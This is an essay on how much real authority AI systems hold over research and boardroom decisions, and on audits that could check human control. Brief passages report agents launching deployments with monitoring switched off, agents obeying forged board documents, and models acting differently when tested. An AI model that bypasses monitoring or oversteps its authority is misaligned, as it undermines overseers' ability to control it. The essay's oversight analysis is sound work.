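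Suppose the platform starts with 300 possible targets and sends 30 to executives, who fund three. Each stage rejects 90% of its candidates, but the platform makes 270 of the 297 rejections, or 91%, and the executives probably never hear of those targets.

The same thing happens when the company designs compounds. Recursion says it makes about 330 compounds for each advanced candidate, compared with an industry average of more than 2,500. Khan told Fierce Biotech that the company simulates more and makes less, "because you only make the things you have a lot of conviction in". This saves a lot of time and money, but it also gives researchers fewer chances to find the models' errors in laboratory tests, because they can test only the compounds that are made.

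However, counting rejections exaggerates the platform's power. Perhaps any competent biologist would have discarded most of the 270 rejected targets. Human scientists have always drawn up shortlists too, and they tend to favour targets familiar from the literature. AI has changed the outcome only as far as its 30 targets differ from the 30 that people would have picked.

People also do not automatically act on what the platform offers. Recursion has built the drug companies Roche and Genentech large maps of how genes affect cells, which they search for new drug targets. By February 2026, they had accepted six maps but had started only one drug programme based on them. In August, Recursion (2026) announced that the first new neuroscience target from the collaboration had entered early research. The maps clearly influence where Roche and Genentech look, but the companies have been slow to fund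 work on what they find.

Trials also limit the damage a bad shortlist can do. A poor drug that a model ranks highly will usually fail in patients, as REC-994 did, and executives can then stop developing it. But if the model leaves out a good drug, the company never tests it, so executives can't tell the mistake from a correct rejection. The objection is therefore strongest at the start of drug development, where the evidence is weak and rejected options go untested, and weakest at Phase 3, where a committee spends months on a single drug.

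Executives can decide how the list gets made, even though they can't review 300 targets themselves. They could require that three of the 30 places go to randomly chosen targets that the platform rejected, or that several go to targets for which its predictions are especially uncertain, much as a higher κ favors uncertain candidates in a materials laboratory. If the randomly chosen targets did as well as the rest in laboratory tests, the company would have reason to doubt the ranking, but with only three a year, it would take a long time to find out.

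## AI in boardrooms and executive offices

Sanofi's agent only advises the people on its drug development committee. Other organisations have announced AI systems as members of their boards. How much power this gave a system depends on whether it could vote, whether it could commit the organisation to a contract, purchase or investment, and whether people could overrule it.

### AI on the board

In May 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL used about 50 measures to assess the risks of investing in biotechnology companies, and the firm hoped to avoid companies likely to fail. Hong Kong law would not normally have allowed a program to be a director. In 2017 the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, told The Nikkei that VITAL had observer status and no vote. However, the board had reportedly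 agreed not to invest in any company without VITAL's support. If its members kept to this, VITAL had an informal veto, though they could have dropped the rule at any time. The firm had stopped using VITAL by 2019.

*AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) quotes the Abu Dhabi investment group International Holding Company's (IHC) announcement of a new "Board Observer" position for an AI system called Aiden Insight. G42, another Abu Dhabi company, developed the system, which follows the board's discussions live and offers analysis and recommendations. Board observers normally attend and speak without voting, so IHC's directors can overrule Aiden Insight by voting as they see fit.

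Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board "with voting rights". SKAI analyses the board's decisions since 2008, along with internal and external rules. Marabai reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. Some of these are large decisions, as Ospanov lists buying or selling 10% or more of another company among the board's powers.

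One vote still gives SKAI little formal power. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI, with Kazakhstan's prime minister as chairman. If a proposal needs five votes, SKAI's vote matters only when exactly four of the seven people are in favour. If each of them independently approved 90% of proposals, this would happen about 2% of the time, or for roughly two of the 79 matters that the board considered in 2025. (Absences, or a casting vote for the chairman, would change the result.)

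SKAI could have much more influence through its advice than through its own vote. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, it produces recommendations and decisions on each agenda item. If the other directors read these before they vote, SKAI could affect seven votes besides its own.

It is also unclear how seriously Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund takes the vote it gave SKAI, its AI board member. Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, reported that SKAI would attend its first meeting in test mode. The fund's announcement doesn't explain how SKAI votes or who can overrule it. The fund introduced SKAI as an independent member, but the four independent directors in its own report are all people.

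| System | Could it vote? | Could it bind the organisation? | Could people overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | No | No, although it may have had an informal veto | Yes, by dropping the informal rule |
| Aiden Insight | No, if it is an ordinary observer | No | Yes, by ignoring its advice |
| SKAI | Yes, with one vote in eight, though the vote may be open to legal challenge | Not alone | Yes, by outvoting it, and the government can also change the board |

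### A shop run by Claude

An AI system can have much more control without a seat on a board. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

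In practice, Claudius could commit the shop to small sales without asking anyone. It had no formal authority, and the people running the trial could overrule it or switch it off.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, an AI agent, ran a shop badly. Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, even though they made up almost all of its customers. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

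In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which supervised Claudius. The business mostly stopped losing money, but Anthropic gave the chief executive little of the credit. When Claudius asked to treat customers leniently, Seymour Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer seems to have helped more.

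The Wall Street Journal tested a similar shop in its newsroom, where reporters bypassed the AI chief executive by forging board documents that suspended its authority. The agents accepted the documents, and the shop gave away much of its stock. Rules about whose approval an AI agent needs work only if the agent can recognise a genuine approval.

In Project Vend, an AI called Claudius decided what to buy, continue and drop, though the products were snacks and office novelties. It also got quick feedback from sales, which a head of research choosing a field does not. The first trial used a model from early 2025, so its losses are weak evidence about what current systems could do. But the trial does show that people can hand over everyday business decisions to an AI before it is good at making them, at least when mistakes cost little money.

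### What the surveys asked

Surveys of executives seem to show far more delegation than these cases do. In a poll of 200 British business leaders in the second half of 2025, 62% said they used AI to make most of their decisions, according to Systems Digest's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, a copy of a Confluent press release. Confluent, which sells software for handling data in real time, commissioned the poll from the research agency 3Gem.

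The wording varies even within Confluent's publicity. *Quick Thinking 2.0*, Confluent's page advertising the full report, says that 62% of leaders use AI "to make their decisions", with no mention of a majority. *UK bosses can’t make decisions without AI*, Finance Derivative's version of the press release, adds that "millions of UK bosses have handed off key decision-making responsibilities to AI". Neither includes the survey question, so we can't tell which description is closest to what the leaders meant.

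The leaders' other answers suggest that many still use their own judgement. Confluent reports that 59% frequently rely on gut instinct. Since 62% use AI for their decisions, at least 21% must do both. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* quotes the report's finding that 18% don't use AI for decisions at all.

The press release also lists decisions that leaders use AI to guide, including whether to use AI (47%), when to introduce it (33%), and hiring and firing (27%). None of these is about which research to fund or stop.

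Some of the findings are more worrying for human control. Confluent reports that 70% of leaders second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with AI, and that 46% rely on AI more than on their colleagues' advice. Managers in the Nvidia forecasting experiment did worse with ChatGPT than with their peers, so this reliance on AI could be a bad habit. But 3Gem surveyed only 200 people, so each percentage could be wrong by up to seven points even if the respondents had been chosen at random. Confluent also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells real-time data software and its press release reports that 91% would feel more confident using AI if it had real-time data.

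A poll for the software company SAP has a similar problem. Wakefield Research surveyed 300 senior executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue in December 2024. Its best-known result, 44%, has appeared in three versions:

- In SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), these executives "would override a decision they had already planned to make based on AI insights".
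- In SAP's *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), an infographic about the same poll, they "would trust generative AI to override a decision they were planning to make".
- In Fortune (2025), they "defer to the technology’s reasoning over their own insights".

An executive who changes her mind after learning something new from an AI system fits the first version. If the information was good, she used her authority well. The infographic suggests that the AI system overrides the executive, while Fortune reports what executives say they would do as something they already do. The poll also found that 38% would trust AI to make business decisions for them, which is closer to delegation but still hypothetical.

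SAP was careless with other details too. Its press release compares executives' confidence in AI with their confidence in family and friends, while the infographic compares it with confidence in colleagues and friends. SAP also gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, which would require about 1,000 respondents. It surveyed 300, so the margin should be up to 5.7 points. Like Confluent, SAP used the results to promote a product, in this case one for managing company data.

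Even a precise poll would be hard to interpret, because "using AI to make a decision" can mean many things. Suppose a head of research has to decide whether to stop a project. She might ask an AI system what the project has cost, have it summarise the team's latest report, or ask it whether to stop the project. She might also tell it to cancel the project if a test score falls below some level. In each case, she could truthfully tell a pollster that she used AI to make the decision. Looking up the cost leaves the decision with her, but if she follows a recommendation that she can't assess, the AI system has largely made the decision.

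Executives who describe their own use of AI tend to say they use it mainly for information. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What Would CEOs Let AI Decide Tomorrow?*, Janine Seebeck, who runs the security company BeyondTrust, says she still makes the same kinds of decisions but gets better and faster information. She says she uses the time she saves to test her own thinking.

The same article describes research by Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, who found that managers reviewed documents less carefully when they thought an AI "employee" had produced them. If executives behave similarly, an AI system that only supplies information could still influence their decisions more than they realise.

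### What company law requires

Company law determines who has the right to make decisions and who is responsible for the results. Delaware's rules are especially relevant because OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or software. A Delaware corporation could therefore give an AI system a role like Aiden Insight's but could not make it a director.

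Boards can let executives choose which research to fund, and executives can let an AI agent start any experiment below a certain cost. Delaware's courts distinguish between delegating work and abdicating the duty to direct the company. A board that sets clear limits and can take back the authority it delegates is probably only delegating. The rule that directors must be human therefore does little to ensure that humans make everyday research decisions.

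Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and employees. They may also rely on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. The law refers to an expert "person", so an AI system probably would not qualify. But if a head of research signs a report that an AI agent wrote, the directors can probably rely on it as her report. They would have much the same protection whether she had spent five minutes or a week checking it.

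Directors can't be completely passive. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had met for about two hours, heard a 20-minute presentation and not read the agreement. A board that approved a merger on an AI system's advice without asking questions might also be found grossly negligent.

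In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ruling requires directors to make some effort to raise *E*, their probability of being informed. But the requirement is weak for most research decisions, because courts rarely second-guess ordinary business choices, and since 1986 Delaware has allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness.

Kazakhstan has a similar law, but its government put SKAI on a board anyway. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, points out that under the country's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person may be a director, and directors may not delegate their duties. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, Samruk-Kazyna cited a separate law under which the fund's sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this law establishes who chooses the directors but creates no separate rule about who is eligible.

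He is mainly concerned that someone could challenge the board's decisions in court. When directors vote in writing without meeting, for example, a person would have to sign SKAI's ballot, and a court might treat that as forbidden delegation. He suggests that investors ask for a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision SKAI took part in.

Even if a court cancelled SKAI's vote, SKAI could still influence the board, because the other directors could read the same recommendations and vote the same way. Two Delaware boards might each approve a $500 million drug trial that an AI system recommended, one after questioning the evidence for a week and the other after accepting the summary. Both approvals would bind their companies, and the directors, not the AI system, would be answerable for them. The law gives both boards formal authority, but only the first clearly had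 real authority over the decision.

### When AI doesn't need formal authority

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) gives a reason to expect that the most capable AI systems won't need seats on boards. Gans builds on the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. In Gans's model, each manager makes one of several connected decisions. The company gains when a decision is right in itself and when the decisions fit together.

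An AI strategist can affect a decision in two ways. If it has control, its choice goes ahead. If it only has influence, it makes a recommendation, which the manager follows with probability ρ (rho) and otherwise ignores. Write *s* for the probability that the AI strategist is right and *m* for the probability that the manager is right. Leaving aside how well the decisions fit together, the right choice goes ahead with probability *s* under control, and under influence with probability

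ρ*s* + (1 − ρ)*m*

Giving the AI strategist control therefore improves the chance of a right decision by

(1 − ρ)(*s* − *m*)

The gain shrinks as managers become more willing to follow the advice, and disappears if they always follow it. Gans compares a decision about a supply chain, where there is plenty of data, with a decision about entering a new market, where there is little. His invented numbers give these results:

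| | Supply chain | New market |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategist is right (*s*) | 90% | 70% |
| Manager is right (*m*) | 80% | 60% |
| Manager follows the advice (ρ) | 85% | 40% |
| Right decision if AI has influence | 88.5% | 64% |
| Right decision if AI has control | 90% | 70% |
| Gain from control | 1.5 points | 6 points |

The AI strategist is ten points better than the manager on both the supply chain and the new market, but giving it formal control adds four times as much in the new market. This is because managers already accept most of its advice on the supply chain, where its analysis is strongest. Gans concludes that AI needs less formal authority in the areas where it is best.

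Giving AI formal authority also adds little where it is very weak, because its choices wouldn't be much better than the manager's. Gans therefore expects the gain to be highest in between, where AI has become useful but people don't yet trust it. He suggests that companies might give AI formal control in such areas, under human oversight, and withdraw it once managers follow the advice willingly. Sanofi did roughly the opposite when it gave its agent's advice a prominent place but left the decision to people.

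Gans's full formula also includes the benefit of decisions that fit together. In his supply chain example, a human strategist gains more from control than the AI does only if this benefit exceeds about a fifth of the value of getting the decision right. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment, and he assumes rather than shows that AI is better with data and people are better at judgement.

His most doubtful assumption is that managers' trust depends on the quality of the analysis. The analysts in the Anthropic experiment sided with the agent 86% of the time, even though a coin flip had determined its side. AI advice can evidently persuade people without being better than the alternative.

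Formal authority may give executives little protection if they usually follow an AI system's advice. Suppose that an AI system is right about which projects to fund 50% of the time and a head of research is right 60% of the time, but she follows its advice in 86% of cases. The right choice then goes ahead 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% if the system had formal control. By keeping the final say, she recovers only 1.4 of the ten percentage points that she would gain by ignoring the system.

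## Evidence that would separate real delegation from claims

An executive who studies every proposal and one who accepts whatever an AI system recommends sign the same forms. Both companies can truthfully say that people make the final decisions. To tell the two apart, we need records that would look different in each case.

Suppose we think it equally likely that a head of research judges proposals for herself and that she rubber-stamps them. Her signature is on every approved proposal either way, so it shouldn't change our estimate. We then pick one of her decisions at random and find that she spotted a serious flaw in an agent's reasoning before anyone else mentioned it. If executives who judge for themselves do this in 10% of decisions and rubber-stampers in 1% (both figures are invented), the odds that she judges for herself rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

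### Records behind the common claims

| Claim | Records we should expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI leads our research" | Research questions that first appear in an agent's proposal, followed by money and computing power | Requests in which people had already chosen the question and the measure of success |
| "People remain in charge" | A list of decisions reserved for people, views that approvers wrote down before seeing the AI's advice, and good results when someone plants bad proposals | Approvers who can't explain what they approved, or an agent that made a reserved decision |
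| "AI sits on our board" | A legally valid appointment, and minutes that record the AI's vote separately | Observer status, or no vote that ever differed from the chairman's |
| "AI only advises us" | A log of the advice and the decision, including cases where people had good reasons to depart from the advice | Projects that start or stop before anyone has discussed the advice |

The first claim is hard to test because people use it to mean two different things. Anthropic means work that Claude does under human supervision, as the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes, but someone who hears that AI "leads" research could easily think that the AI chooses what to research. Paraphrases can also change the meaning. GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the same work as having "only high-level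 supervision", although under Anthropic's definition people also correct the AI's course and approve its output.

If a company did mean that AI chooses the research, we should look for where each research question first appeared. In the training recipe example, the question was whether models fail at long tasks because they lose track of the goal. If an agent suggested this before any person had, and the company then worked on it for six months, that would be good evidence for the stronger claim. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed AI system that sets its own research agenda. But it also found that AI companies don't systematically report how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements came from AI's ideas, so an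 undisclosed example is possible.

The claim that people remain in charge is even harder to verify, because most of the evidence companies offer for it would exist even if it were false. A committee that approves proposals without scrutiny also has a charter, a chairman and signed approvals.

### Asking approvers what the AI did

In their work on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, and one of them is about high-stakes decisions. Whenever people decided to launch a large training run, divide computing power between teams or deploy a model, they would fill in a short survey. They would tick every statement that applied:

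- AI generated the initial options that people chose from.
- AI provided analysis that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- AI made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes.
- AI flagged risks that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe what oversight people had exercised over it.

The first and fourth statements are the most informative about control. If approvers tick the first, AI has taken over some of what Fama and Jensen call initiation. If they tick the fourth as well, AI may have real authority over the decision. At a company where approvers often tick the first but rarely the fourth, people choose from an AI-written list but still rework what they choose.

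Chan and colleagues rate this measure's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because a company first has to define which decisions count. They suggest building the survey into existing approvals, so that nobody could sign off on a training run without answering it.

The weak point is that approvers describe their own independence. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Approvers might also be honestly mistaken, as many of the analysts in the Anthropic experiment seem to have been. A company could check their answers against its agents' logs. If an approver reports that AI only supplied data, but the log records that she read an AI recommendation before writing anything herself, her answer needs correcting.

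The survey doesn't measure whether the decisions were good, so Chan and colleagues suggest reading it alongside the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects. They would be worried if both rose together.

### Time and permissions

Another proposed measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would record what is on a researcher's screen, and an AI system would sort the activity into categories. Some categories would cover ordinary research, such as designing experiments or interpreting data, and others would cover work with AI, such as directing agents or reviewing their output. A large shift from ordinary research to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation.

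Review time per proposal matters more for control than total review time. If a researcher keeps spending five hours a week on review while the number of agent proposals rises from 10 to 60 a week, her time per proposal falls from 30 minutes to five, a drop that the weekly total would not show.

Time-tracking misses thinking that happens away from the computer, and it can't measure how hard someone is concentrating. Researchers may also object to it. As proposed, it covers researchers but not the executives above them. A company could record how long an executive has a proposal open before she approves it, but a three-minute review would prove little if she had already spent a month discussing the idea with her team.

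Chan and colleagues also propose that companies list the actions AI systems may take and how much human review each requires. The actions could include changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. Making the list should be fairly easy, because a company can't run agents without deciding what they may do. But the list has to be specific, because "agents may run experiments" could cover ten minutes on one chip or a week on ten thousand.

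The list describes policy and the survey describes practice, so they are most useful together. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every training run above $1 million, and its surveys show that approvers adopted the agent's recommendation unchanged 98% of the time. The approvers may have little influence despite the strict rule, or the agent may be very good, which neither measure can rule out.

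RAND's paper helps in deciding how strict the list should be. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it treats an agent's autonomy as one determinant of how much oversight the agent needs. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insiders' access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. I take this to mean that low autonomy alone doesn't justify light oversight. An agent that only cleans the data for a company's next main model makes few choices, but its mistakes could end up in the product. An agent that invents its own experiments on a toy model, with one chip and no other access, can do much less harm.

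### What agents can do without asking

Pistillo and colleagues add a measure of how much computing power agents may use for experiments at their own discretion, which indicates what they could achieve with their own ideas. They describe computing power as a clear constraint on AI progress, and cite an estimate that even a company employing all the world's most brilliant people would probably make less progress than today's companies if it had a hundredth of their computing power.

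The measure should cover groups of agents that can coordinate, because 500 agents that can each spend $1,000 a day together control over $180 million a year. It should also record who chose the research question. In the Anthropic project where agents spent about $18,000 looking for a better way to supervise a stronger model, they had a lot of discretion over methods and none over the goal. If they had spent the same amount on a question they chose themselves, they would have been setting the direction of research.

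Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report the automation level for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because average levels can hide such a line.

One proposal for authorisation is that companies name the decisions they commit to keeping in human hands. These could include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening oversight of agents, choosing which version of a model to keep developing, and retiring a model. According to the same source, it is still unclear which decisions AI companies would reserve for people regardless of how capable agents become.

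Such a list would make some claims testable. If "people remain in charge" means that people approve every internal deployment, one deployment without human approval disproves it. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision, whether by accident or on purpose. A report of no such cases could mean either that the limits worked or that nobody noticed a violation. OpenAI has disclosed cases in which agents launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

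Where people let agents act first and intervene afterwards, their control depends partly on how quickly they intervene. Pistillo and colleagues would measure this time from the agent's action to the monitor's warning, then to human review, and finally to a fix. They are especially worried about surges in warnings. If people reviewed 50 warnings a week, the rate Anthropic has reported, they would need 100 weeks to clear an incident that produced 5,000. People would presumably work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

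### Why the override rate misleads

An excellent reviewer and a useless one can reject AI proposals equally often, so counting rejections isn't enough to show whether approvers think for themselves.

Suppose agents make 1,000 proposals in a year and 20 of them are bad. One reviewer finds and rejects exactly those 20. Another rejects 20 at random without reading any proposals. Both have an override rate of 2%. An auditor then secretly seeds the real proposals with 50 deliberately flawed ones, and both reviewers carry on as before.

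| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Real proposals overridden | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Bad real proposals overridden | 20 of 20 | 0.4 of 20 |
| Good real proposals overridden | 0 of 980 | 19.6 of 980 |
| Seeded flawed proposals overridden | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Normally we could see only the first row, because nobody has a list of which real proposals are bad. The seeded proposals solve this because the auditor knows the right answer for all 50. Pistillo and colleagues suggest using the share of proposals that people override to measure whether they form their own judgement on non-delegable decisions.

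The share of flawed proposals caught is not enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 and one who tossed a coin would catch about 25. The auditor should subtract the share of sound proposals that the reviewer also rejects. The careful reviewer then scores 100 percentage points, while the random reviewer, the coin-tosser and the one who rejects everything all score about zero. Finding proposals known to be sound takes more work, but a company could use old projects that succeeded, disguised as new proposals.

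The test also needs enough seeded proposals to give a precise result. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 49% to 94%. If she catches 40 out of 50, the interval narrows to about 67% to 89%. This is a serious problem for strategic decisions because they are rare. If executives make 40 large decisions a year, adding 50 fake proposals would make most of the proposals they read fictitious. The test is much better suited to frequent approvals, such as those for medium-sized experiments. For the largest decisions, I think an outsider would learn more by questioning the executives about each one, as in a comprehension audit.

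A test with seeded flaws also can't detect an agent that steers people between two reasonable options. An executive might catch all 50 bad proposals and still choose whichever productivity measure or benchmark the agent steered them toward. To detect that, a company would have to repeat the Anthropic experiment on its own executives. Because this would involve giving them arbitrary advice, the company should try it only on choices that don't matter much.

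### When people know about the test

Other industries already test reviewers this way. Pistillo and colleagues mention that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. American clinical laboratories must process test samples, whose results the tester already knows, alongside real patients' samples, and they face sanctions if they don't.

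People and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect people to catch less in ordinary work than the results suggest. For example, an executive who learns that auditors are coming in March will read her proposals more carefully that month than she usually does.

Permanent testing would partly turn this into an advantage. A reviewer who finds only one bad proposal in every 400, as in the earlier example, may conclude that checking is pointless. If auditors add enough flawed proposals to make one in 20 bad, and she still catches half of them, she finds one in every 40. She then has a reason to read every proposal, because any of them might be a test. Her results would still show more care than she would take without testing, but she would take that care with real proposals too.

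Making the fake proposals takes the most work. Each one needs plausible data, a coherent argument and a flaw that a good reviewer could find. If each takes a researcher two days, 50 take 100 working days, and reviewers also spend time on projects that don't exist. Somebody outside the approval process has to keep the list of fakes and stop any that people approve, or the company could pay for a training run that an auditor designed to fail.

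A company that writes its own proposals with deliberate flaws can also make those flaws easy to spot. Executives would do very well at catching a misplaced decimal point in a budget, but this would reveal very little about whether they can recognise a poor research direction. It would be better for an outsider to write the proposals, but the outsider would need to know the company's research in detail, and companies have been least willing to give that kind of access.

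### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

Chan and colleagues rate the survey of high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would protect companies, but an average across five could hide one that had delegated nearly everything. Even METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, could not publish most of its strongest evidence.

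Companies have reasons to describe AI's role differently to different people. An AI company that wants investors to expect fast growth benefits if they believe its models are building the next ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering prospectus as making this the company's core business plan and warning that rivals will beat it if the plan fails. Chan and colleagues point out that companies might understate automation to governments for fear of intervention. Anthropic's safety policy also creates an incentive to understate it, since the company's duties may grow once AI has dramatically accelerated its research.

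A rule based on automation levels would be easy to evade. If a state capped the share of research that AI could lead, a company could have agents pause halfway through each task until an employee clicked "continue", then argue that people were closely directing the work. The reported share would fall, but control over the research would not change. Tests that plant flaws in the work are harder to evade, because the employee would have to notice the flaws.

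One easy check is to compare what a company tells different audiences in the same month. If executives tell investors that AI is close to running the research and tell regulators that people direct all of it, at least one statement needs explaining. They could both be true if the first describes who does the work and the second who authorises it, but the company should then be able to say which decisions each statement covers.

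### What Anthropic's filing discloses

Anthropic registered for its share offering in October 2026 and amended the filing on 2 November. Pistillo and colleagues cite the amended version for the statement that Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions. Anthropic can't break a commitment it is only considering, for decisions it hasn't specified, so the statement is of little use as a test.

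Other parts of the filing describe the risk in more detail than the remedy. Anthropic tells investors that flaws could pass from one generation of its models to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also says new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it gets them right. That could be true whether people rely on AI-written assessments to make those calls or do the assessments themselves.

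Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so it deserves more weight than a blog post. But companies write the risk section partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which encourages them to mention everything that might go wrong. A warning that AI could outpace human evaluation is therefore weak evidence that this is already happening.

The filing is more informative about formal authority. Mowshowitz explains that a single share controlled by the founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. This makes clear who can overrule whom at the top of the company, but not how much the founders know about the research they can overrule.

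### What California may require

California already requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law, Senate Bill 53, limits this reporting to incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. If an agent approved a large training run on its own, the developer would probably not have to report it unless somebody got hurt. Chan and colleagues point out that developers must also describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. A developer could meet that requirement without saying who chooses its research.

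In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, and he released the results on 18 November. They come closer to the measures above than any earlier proposal from a US state that I know of. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists these among the recommendations:

- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
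- The state would license independent auditors, and might choose which auditor examines which company.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Protections for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.
- The government could limit the use of AI to design AI.

Pistillo and colleagues add that the agency behind the recommendations wants to require companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic has done voluntarily. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment, so auditors could see some decisions before a model's release.

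Disclosing how much computing power a company uses to automate research would be useful but easy to misread. The total includes computing power used by agents that write code to a person's exact instructions. The share that agents can allocate as they choose might be small, but it is the part that matters for who sets the direction of research. A legislator who wanted to know who decides would need to ask for both the total and that share.

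The proposal to have the state assign auditors addresses a weakness in the audits. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they want to keep working with them. A company might not work again with an auditor who planted 50 flawed proposals and reported that its executives had approved 45 of them.

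These are recommendations, and legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December. Newsom will soon leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign any that pass. One part of the system is already law. Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, passed on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). At the federal level, Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much they have handed to agents, and they want a federal task force to write a common standard quickly.

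Even a strict version of these rules would cover AI developers but not most other companies that use AI in research. Drug companies tell regulators a great deal about their trials, but not what an AI agent recommended before a committee voted. Sanofi could clear up much of the uncertainty about its own committee by publishing how often Plai's recommendations differed from the committee's view, which of the two was followed, and how those drugs later did in trials.
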